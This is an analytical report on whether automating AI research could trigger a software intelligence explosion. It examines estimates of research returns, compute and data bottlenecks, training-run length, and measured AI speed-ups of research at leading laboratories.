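The best data come from chess. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studied Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved for years. Its developers measure how much each change adds to the program's playing strength. They also know how much strength extra computing time adds, so each change can be converted into an equivalent saving in computation. The paper measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes, and estimated an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is a little more than one standard error below the threshold, so it is weak evidence against acceleration.

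They also looked at image recognition, reinforcement learning, linear programming, and SAT solvers, which are programs that search for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The median estimate was above 1 in all four fields, but none of the four results was statistically distinguishable from 1. Each field had only one data point for efficiency, its average growth rate, and they measured effort by counting the people who had written relevant papers. Epoch AI gives more weight to chess for this reason, although improving a chess program is a much narrower task than improving a language model.

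Ho and Whitfill used counts of published papers to estimate *r* for three areas of AI. Their central estimate was 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for image recognition and reinforcement learning extend well below it.

Papers are a crude measure of effort, partly because a count of language papers misses relevant work in other fields. Language models depend on residual connections, which pass information around layers of a network, and researchers in image recognition did much of the work behind them. Ho and Whitfill tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew by about 0.85 log points a year and compute spending by 1.3. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, which puts growth in total effort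 at about 1.15. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1, so *r* is about 0.96, roughly half the estimate from papers. This measure excludes researchers outside OpenAI, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly. Including them would raise *r*.

| Field | Measure of research effort | r | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
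| Image recognition | Papers | 1.26 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | Papers | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | Calculated from Ho and Whitfill's growth rates |
| AI research, after adjustments | Researchers in image recognition, then judgement | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | Davidson and Houlden |

Chan and colleagues use the estimates from papers to calculate how quickly progress would speed up. Averaged over the three fields, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

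A *λ* of 1.40 is suspicious, though, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Most writers expect *λ* to be below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. With that value and the same *r*, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about three years. Two people can therefore agree that *r* is about 1.4 and still disagree by a factor of two about how long the tenfold speed-up takes.

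### Whether growing compute inflates the estimates

Nearly all the data on AI come from years when the supply of chips was growing very quickly. More chips let researchers run more experiments, and the gains from innovations that help more at larger scale count as software progress in the data. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, which may mean that software research depends on better hardware. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so the true *r* could be lower than the estimates.

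The correction could be large enough to put all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. They guess that compute supplies two thirds of research effort, and if so, holding compute constant divides their estimates by three. The size of the correction depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and get different results from two versions of the same model.

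A smaller weight on compute brings *r* back to the threshold. Suppose that cutting AI researchers' computing power to a tenth would make them work 2.5 times more slowly. This implies a weight of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour. Suppose also that a leading developer's compute grows fourfold a year, its labour 1.6-fold after allowing for duplication, and its software efficiency 3.5-fold. Total effort then grows about 2.3-fold a year, and *r* is 1.5. With compute fixed, only labour's weight counts, which lowers *r* to 0.9.

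Small changes to these guesses can reverse the answer. If software efficiency grows fourfold a year, *r* is 0.99. If each doubling of training efficiency is also worth slightly more than one doubling of research labour, because it makes the AI researchers more capable, *r* rises to about 1.1. But if researchers with a tenth of the compute would work three times more slowly instead of 2.5 times, the original 0.9 falls to about 0.7. These inputs support a probability of about one half that software progress can accelerate on its own. Tadepalli, whose model adds a separate condition for the range of tasks that AI can do, gets an explosion in 49% of simulations.

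Other corrections raise *r*. Most estimates leave out progress after pretraining, including reinforcement learning and better tools. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Chan and colleagues object that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius, in which case gains in ability matter more than the estimates assume. AI researchers might also learn to get more from small experiments.

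Davidson and Houlden try to include all of this. They begin with an *r* of 1.4, an earlier estimate for image recognition, and adjust it step by step:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI researchers more capable, not only more numerous | 2.8 |
| Progress after pretraining also counts | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
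| Researchers can no longer pick the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The increases multiply *r* by almost 3, and the reductions slightly more than cancel this out. Some of the steps are based on evidence. The fall from 3 to 1.7 uses Hernandez and Brown's finding that efficiency doubled every 16 months at a fixed level of performance, compared with 9 months in the later study. The doubling in the first adjustment is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Other steps are guesses, and the final range of 0.4 to 3.6 is simply a factor of three in each direction. That range includes both a loop that fades quickly and one that accelerates sharply.

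As a check, Davidson and Houlden also estimate *r* for running costs alone, ignoring gains in ability, and get a value between 1 and 2. This is reassuring for readers who distrust the conversion of ability into numbers of researchers, but the estimate relies on the same image recognition data.

### A simulation of the explosion

Davidson and Houlden put their estimates into a simulation that starts when AI can fully automate AI research. They define this as being able to replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The simulation assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to understand new systems, make them safe or check that they are legal.

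The simulation first needs to know how much faster software progress becomes when this AI arrives. Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates:

- Five AI researchers, asked directly, gave answers that imply about a 10-fold speed-up in software. When asked to estimate the sources of the speed-up separately, they gave answers that imply 28-fold.
- AI 2027's interviews with researchers about working with less compute imply 21-fold.
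- AI 2027's own analysis gives 5-fold for an AI system that matches the best human coders, which may be a similar level of ability.
- The growth equation gives 15-fold. Having 30 times as many researchers contributes a factor of 2.8, and having each think 30 times as fast contributes 5.5, since faster thinking doesn't lead to duplication.

They choose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements. Their other inputs are an *r* of 0.4 to 3.6, a duplication exponent of 0.15 to 0.6, and limits 6 to 16 OOMs away.

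Each run starts with a software doubling time of three months, the estimated recent pace, and divides it by the initial speed-up. At the median, the first doubling takes about 11 days. After every doubling, the simulation adjusts the time for the next one using the formula above, then subtracts a fixed amount from *r*, chosen so that *r* reaches zero when software reaches its limits. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between software's starting point and its limits, and progress slows from then on.

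| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Chips and software together have recently increased effective compute about tenfold a year. Three years of progress at that rate would be a thousandfold gain, which is what a fast takeoff requires. Davidson and Houlden put the probability that software alone could supply this gain within one year at nearly 60%, if AI has fully automated AI research and people don't slow it down. More or better chips would raise the probability.

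That 57% depends mostly on the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently produced half of all progress, so a thousandfold gain needs six years' worth of software progress. If *r* remained exactly 1 and the pace held constant after the initial speed-up, a sixfold speed-up would be just enough to fit those six years into one. Their distribution gives about a 60% chance of a speed-up that large, close to the full simulation's result. The value of *r* and the distance to the limits matter more for the chance of ten years' progress, which requires a fast pace to last much longer.

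Davidson and Houlden illustrate the result with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of what a millionfold gain in effective compute might bring. A company would go from 30,000 AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person and much more capable than the best human expert.

The simulation treats training time crudely, but the results hardly changed in a version where developers use some of each software gain to shorten training runs. In another version, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before it takes over the research completely. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years' progress rose to 32%, probably because this version starts with a higher *r* and limits that are further away.

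Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. Its weakest part is probably the assumption that *r* declines steadily, which they chose for simplicity. There is little evidence for any particular path. Returns could collapse long before software reaches its limits if further progress needed huge experiments that a fixed stock of chips couldn't run, or they could stay high until software was within an order of magnitude of those limits.

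### Diminishing returns in other sciences

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) doubts that returns to research could stay high enough for long. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back, so that the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier. Drug companies produced more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that returns fall because the remaining problems are harder, not because of the researchers, so replacing people with AI systems would not remove the cause.

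The growth equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which happens whenever *β* is positive. Progress can still accelerate if the research workforce grows quickly enough to compensate. Moore's law, one of Thorstad's own examples, illustrates this. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, so companies needed about eighteen times as much research effort to keep up the same pace, or a little over four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors, so *r* was far above 1 even though the field is known for diminishing returns.

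Estimates of *r* are much lower for the American economy as a whole. Epoch AI cites a figure of about 0.32, and got 0.25 when it tried to reproduce it. If AI research came to resemble the average field, its feedback loop would fade quickly. Davidson and Houlden's last adjustment, from 1.7 to 1.2, allows for some movement in that direction, but it is small compared with the gap between software and the rest of the economy.

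Thorstad argues more convincingly that evidence of high returns to research at one time doesn't show that returns would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers had cited the large difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could design. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The data on *r* have a similar weakness, because they come from a decade or so in which language models were new.

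A takeoff within a year requires less than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks, in which AI becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Five to seven doublings of software efficiency would be enough alongside growth in compute, and software has improved by more than that since 2012. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Diminishing returns are therefore a strong objection to ten years' progress in one year, but a much weaker objection to three years' progress in the same time.

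Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. This doesn't stop the loop by itself, because more efficient software allows more AI researchers to run, even if each is no more intelligent than before. But it weakens the assumption behind Davidson and Houlden's first adjustment, which doubled *r* because better training was expected to make AI researchers much more capable. Without that doubling, and with the other proportional adjustments unchanged, *r* would be well below 1.

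Forecasters have wrongly extrapolated accelerating growth before. In 1960, a well-known study fitted the same kind of curve to world population, which implied that the population would become infinite in 2026. The curve had matched the past well, but birth rates fell, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A software explosion would also level off eventually, but a fast takeoff only requires that the slowdown come after the first five to seven doublings.

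## What could hold software back when compute is fixed

A software explosion requires AI researchers to keep improving software with a fixed stock of chips. They need those chips to test ideas as well as to run themselves, because researchers usually can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, basic research, and generating synthetic data (training material made by AI systems).

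The benefits of some ideas are hard to see without tests on large models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, a change to the transformer that reduces the memory it needs. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so the benefit was hard to see. It became important once models grew much larger.

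If such tests are essential, the software route depends on the compute route. A developer with millions of AI researchers but no spare compute for their experiments would have to wait for more chips to be made and installed.

### A ceiling on speed

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written by Davidson, applies it to AI research:

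*Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight *α* measures the importance of compute, and *ρ* measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other.

Suppose *ρ* is negative and labour grows without limit. *L^ρ* then shrinks towards zero, and only the compute term remains:

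*maximum pace = α^(1/ρ) × K*

With equal weights and a *ρ* of −0.4, the maximum is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. Software progress could then be at most about six times as fast as today, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are.

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is another way of expressing *ρ*:

*σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)*

A *ρ* of −0.4 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.7, and any elasticity below one implies a ceiling. Forethought reports that economists' estimates of *ρ* for other activities range from −1.2 to −0.15, so the ceiling could be anywhere from about 2 to 100. The table also shows the pace with 900 times today's labour, the amount in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, before any allowance for duplicated work.

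| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 900 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | 102 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | None |

Davidson and Houlden used an elasticity of exactly one, the value in the last row. In their simulation, scarce compute can therefore slow research but never stop it from speeding up. A few months before the simulation came out, Davidson had written that this assumption was probably a little too favourable.

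### The case that an explosion would fizzle

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that a lack of compute would probably stop a software explosion early. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They say that if AI research is similar, the explosion would end before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

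They don't show the calculation, but the production function gives much the same answer. With equal weights and a *ρ* of −0.4, a 1% increase in labour initially speeds up progress by 0.5%. After labour has grown tenfold, another 1% adds only 0.28%. The returns to research effort, *r*, fall in the same proportion. If *r* starts at Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2, it drops below 1 once labour has grown only 2.3-fold. It would have to start above about 1.75 for progress to still be accelerating after a tenfold increase.

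However, a fast takeoff needs only five to seven doublings of software efficiency within a year, and each can take longer than the last. If software efficiency had been doubling every 8.4 months and unlimited labour made progress 5.7 times as fast, the first doubling would take about six and a half weeks. If ideas then got harder to find at the rate in Davidson and Houlden's median case, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last, so five would take about 11 months and seven about 18. If ideas got harder to find twice as quickly, even five would take almost 17 months.

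A limit as tight as the one in manufacturing would therefore end an explosion almost immediately, but a fast takeoff might still barely fit into a year. Duplicated work could easily rule that out. If the pace rose only with the 0.6 power of total research effort, the ceiling would be 2.8 instead of 5.7. The ceiling rises in proportion to the compute available for experiments, so extra chips would help, but a chip running experiments can't train the next model at the same time.

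Erdil and Barnett also point out that scientists have already automated much of their work, first with software libraries and laboratory equipment and more recently with AI coding tools, without any explosion of discoveries. This is better evidence that progress is limited by the tasks left to people than that it is limited by experiments, as Erdil and Barnett partly acknowledge. Faster programming can't speed up a project much when everything else in it still moves at human speed, however much compute is available.

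They know of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research and can't rule out a value of one or more. They conclude that people should treat a software-only explosion as unlikely by default, but they base that default on evidence from factories.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The data run up to 2024 and start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

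Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When computing gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace one with the other should shift strongly towards computing. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the mix. If companies minimise their costs, the production function implies:

*ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant*

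The slope of this line is the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 or 0.66 depending on the method. At that value, labour can easily replace compute, there is no ceiling, and an explosion depends only on whether *r* exceeds 1.

They then changed one assumption. As leading models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. The second version therefore replaces the amount of research compute with the number of experiments it can pay for near the size of the leading models:

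*near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute*

The factor *x* accounts for the fact that researchers can learn from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth of the size of a full training run is just as informative, *x* is 1,000. A constant *x* doesn't affect the estimated elasticity.

This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 or 0.42. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers without running more experiments can't raise the pace of progress above today's.

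The two versions differ because compute became cheaper relative to wages while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. As the price of a single arithmetic operation fell sharply, companies put a growing share of their spending into compute, as they would if it could replace researchers. But leading models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment of comparable size rose, and companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

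In the second version, better software doesn't relieve the compute constraint. A better algorithm lets an experiment achieve more with the same chips, but it also improves the leading model that experiments have to keep up with, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. With chips fixed, research effort would reach a limit, and an explosion could then happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, partly because it would mean a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI.

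The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They took that ratio from a news report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies about nine times as much for other research as for final training runs, though the two sources may define research differently. If the true ratio were constant, using the wrong one would do no harm, because it would change only the constant in the equation.

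If the ratio changed over time, that would be a serious problem, especially for the second version. A fixed ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that assuming this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which probably explains much of its very close fit.

Another reason not to take the second result at face value is that the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- or threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. If the number of useful experiments was constant and extra researchers added nothing without more experiments, the companies wasted a lot of money on hiring. Some of the new staff worked on products or operations, but an elasticity of zero still seems too low.

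If the first version were correct, accounting for training compute should have left the estimate about the same, but it fell from 2.58 to below zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu's study is more useful for identifying the disputed assumption than for its numbers. If useful experiments must grow as leading models grow, fixed compute is a severe limit.

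### Learning more from each test

Davidson expects *ρ* in AI research to lie between −0.2 and 0, which would put the ceiling at 32 or higher. This is partly because he doubts that estimates from the rest of the economy apply to AI research. Those estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust a precise ceiling, but the true ceiling could be lower as well as higher.

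Estimates over longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that producers who suddenly gain a lot of labour need time to invent methods that make good use of it. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research within days or weeks. They could certainly redesign an experiment that quickly, but they would have to run it to find out whether the new design gives reliable answers. A laboratory with fixed chips also can't buy different machines, as a factory owner adjusting over many years can.

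Economic estimates also count workers without accounting for smarter ones. Eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if everyone in their field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. That speedup alone would exceed the ceiling of 5.7, so either their guess is too high or the manufacturing figure is too low for AI research. The second explanation is plausible because smarter researchers can choose better experiments and stop bad ones early, but eight guesses are weak evidence.

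Davidson next argues that a ceiling below 10 is implausible in itself, and that even one below 30 seems too low. His reason is that unlimited researchers could run smaller experiments, optimise every part of the process and think of much better ideas. This argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the ceiling is what he and the sceptics disagree about.

The weight on compute, *α*, which Forethought sets at 0.5 and treats as less important, offers better support for a high ceiling. Suppose again that researchers with a tenth of their present compute would work 2.5 times more slowly. With a *ρ* of −0.4, this implies a weight of only 0.29 and a ceiling of about 22. Davidson and Houlden report that researchers interviewed for AI 2027 expected such a cut to slow them by only 40%, which would put the ceiling above 100. Opinions about a tenfold cut are a weak basis for predicting what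 unlimited labour could do, but they do show that even manufacturing's elasticity is compatible with a high ceiling. A low ceiling is also possible, because the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill guess for compute gives a ceiling of 2.8.

Experiments also need less compute as software improves. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then grow together, so fixed compute no longer caps software progress, even if neither labour nor experiments can replace the other. This would fully answer the sceptics if experiments on models of a fixed ability stayed informative, but Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes they don't.

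Davidson replies that the past decade suggests near-frontier experiments aren't essential to algorithmic progress. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. If those experiments had been essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

Josephson thinks this leaves out how large a "small" experiment has become. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips uses little compute compared with training a leading model, but it would have been enormous a few years ago. Such tests may be big enough to identify innovations that help mainly at scale. History fits both accounts, because experiments shrank relative to leading models while growing in absolute terms.

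A software explosion would separate the two, because experiments would stop growing in absolute terms. If OpenAI used 650,000 H100-equivalents for experiments, as in the earlier illustration, it could start by running 6,500 simultaneous tests of 100 chips each. But with 20 million AI researchers, about 3,000 would share each test. They would have a lot of time to think about what to try, and further thinking would presumably help less and less.

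How much they could find this way depends on which innovations remain. Josephson's group tested several known improvements on a language model with 165 million parameters. Three that work at any size together reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 3.5. Based on a review of published work, the group credits the transformer with a reduction by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. The experiments covered only one small model and left out everything after pretraining. The results suggest that researchers limited to very small tests would miss the most valuable discoveries, but a leading laboratory would not face that limit.

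DeepSeek's record supports Davidson to some extent, since scarce compute evidently didn't prevent the company from finding large savings. Export controls restricted its access to the best chips, yet the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1. However, these figures leave out DeepSeek's experiments, and Josephson notes that its most valuable methods work best at scale.

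Davidson's remaining argument is that AI systems need only one way to improve software that requires few compute-intensive tests, such as writing better tools for existing models or speeding up the code that runs them. Cunningham and colleagues explain why these gains may stop early. Code that already runs near the hardware's maximum speed has little left to gain, and if a system needs two processes that each use half of its compute, eliminating the compute used by one only doubles overall efficiency. Fast progress on the parts that take little compute to test could therefore produce a burst of growth that ends when the other parts become the main limit. To reach five to seven doublings, AI would probably have to improve several parts of the process, including some that take a lot of compute to test.

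Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by at least 5 OOMs in under a year despite these limits. Five OOMs is far more than the 1.4 to 2.1 that a fast takeoff needs from software. At a *ρ* of −0.2, 900 times as much labour makes progress ten times as fast, which is twice the highest speed-up required. Compute would then be a serious obstacle to a very large explosion, but a much smaller one to a takeoff that barely qualifies as fast.

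Tadepalli's 49% chance of an explosion doesn't account for any of these limits. His model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments and training, so the chance should be lower if compute for either is scarce.

AI companies could reduce the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then comparing their progress. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. Companies could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still. Most of the useful data is currently kept inside the companies, as Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

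### The length of a training run

Even with enough compute for every experiment, developers would have to wait for models to train. If each leading model took three months, they could train four in succession in a year. For software efficiency to rise 27- to 113-fold over those four generations, each generation would have to raise it 2.3- to 3.3-fold. Gains of that size have recently taken about a year.

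Developers could shorten the runs by giving up some of the improvement. If a new method triples training efficiency, they can train an equally good model in one month instead of three, or spend three months on a better one. Switching permanently to one-month runs would use up one threefold gain, so software would have to improve by a total of 81 to 339 times, or 1.9 to 2.5 OOMs. That extra gain is substantial, but developers would need it only once and could then train twelve models in succession.

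Chan and colleagues note that developers can partly avoid the delay through post-training, which repeatedly improves an already pretrained model. These gains can be large: measured ability jumped from GPT-4o to o3 at about the same pretraining loss. But reinforcement learning also needs compute, and Davidson and Houlden warn that returns may fall steeply when the underlying model stays the same. Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that workarounds for slow training and compute-intensive experiments could still allow a runaway feedback loop. Nobody has shown how far post-training could go before developers needed a new base model.

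Training time is therefore a strong objection to takeoffs that last days or weeks, but a weak one to takeoffs that last a year. It also makes the first months important, because a laboratory that started a three-month run just before a major discovery would have to abandon the run or finish it with outdated methods.

### The supply of data

Models also need training data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), also by Davidson, divides the problem into quantity, quality and coverage (examples of skills missing from the existing data).

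Davidson thinks the quantity of data matters least during a software explosion, because software progress partly consists of getting the same ability from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. This is reasonable as long as software progress does reduce the amount of data needed. He admits that nobody knows how much less data language models now need to learn a given skill from scratch.

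Data quality is harder to dismiss as a constraint. Developers have improved their data by removing poor text, paying experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, and building exercises from existing software. These methods all draw on human knowledge, so once AI systems are better than the best experts, they will have to produce better training material than humans have.

Davidson expects AI systems to overcome a shortage of good training data. Reinforcement learning already produces performance above human level where a computer can check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours of training. AI research suits this approach better than most fields because AI systems can test a proposed change and measure the result. But these tests use compute, and so does the long reasoning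 needed to write better training examples, so a shortage of good data could become a shortage of compute.

Training data would first fall short on AI's own discoveries. Current models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If AI systems replaced it with something better, their successors would have no comparable body of material to learn from. A few papers describing the new method wouldn't be enough, because models still need many more examples than people do. Davidson calls this burden a "paradigm tax". AI systems could reduce it by writing a large body of teaching material or by finding methods that learn from fewer examples.

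He argues that these delays would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Even if every step took 50% longer, each could still be shorter than the one before. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the time an explosion took.

The argument still works if data problems slow each step by roughly the same proportion, but a one-year limit leaves less room for delay. If every step took 50% longer, the speed-up needed from AI researchers would rise from three- to fivefold to about 4.5- to 7.5-fold. The slowdown could also grow with each generation, for example if better teaching material took more and more compute to produce.

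In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, better data accounted for about two thirds of the efficiency gains, measured on a log scale. This suggests that if data stopped improving while recipes for building models kept improving at the same pace, progress would be about a third as fast. For the slowdown to stay within Davidson's factor of two, data would have to keep improving at at least a quarter or so of its former rate. It seems reasonable to expect that from millions of AI researchers, if the experimental results carry over to leading models.

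Data could also limit which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI quickly gets better at improving algorithms but progresses much more slowly at other work. Davidson thinks a method that learns efficiently from digital tasks would probably transfer to the rest of the economy. He calculates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI systems would have over 300 years of experience per occupation to learn from.

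Companies may not want to share such records with an AI developer that could sell the resulting skills to their competitors. Davidson expects them to agree eventually, for a high price or in return for exclusive use. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. On that schedule, AI could far surpass people in software research within the first year and still be learning many other jobs in the second.

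## How much AI already speeds up AI research

By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work at the leading laboratories, and several had published figures on the results. These figures indicate how close developers are to the three- to fivefold speed-up in software progress that a fast takeoff requires. They don't directly test a software explosion, because people still directed the research and new chips kept arriving.

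### What has to be measured

The useful measure is how much faster AI capabilities improve than they would if researchers had no help from AI. Nobody can observe a leading laboratory working without AI, so analysts compare its present pace with its past pace and try to subtract the effects of other changes, such as more chips, more staff or better training methods, that may have little to do with AI labour.

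Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* measures AI's contribution to labour by serial labour acceleration. The acceleration is fourfold if a company would be equally happy to swap its AI tools for staff who do four hours of work in every hour. This speed-up applies to meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. Hiring four times as many people would help much less, because they would duplicate work. In April 2026 Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had produced a fourfold acceleration, even though Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain in productivity.

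Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a researcher spends half of each project writing code, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. The project then takes 56% as long, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, and the researcher might then have to wait for experiments to finish.

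Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies that each researcher gets more than twice as much done. For example, if output is the geometric mean of code and other work, eight times the code with no more of anything else gives 2.8 times the output. The argument assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, but AI-written code may well be longer. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

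Counts of AI activity are an even weaker guide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company was then running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day a human researcher worked. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures how long the agents ran, not what they discovered. OpenAI also warned that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

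Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them can be unreliable. In an early 2025 METR study, people overestimated how much time AI saved on their tasks by 40 percentage points on average (METR, 2026). In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

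### METR inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

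METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

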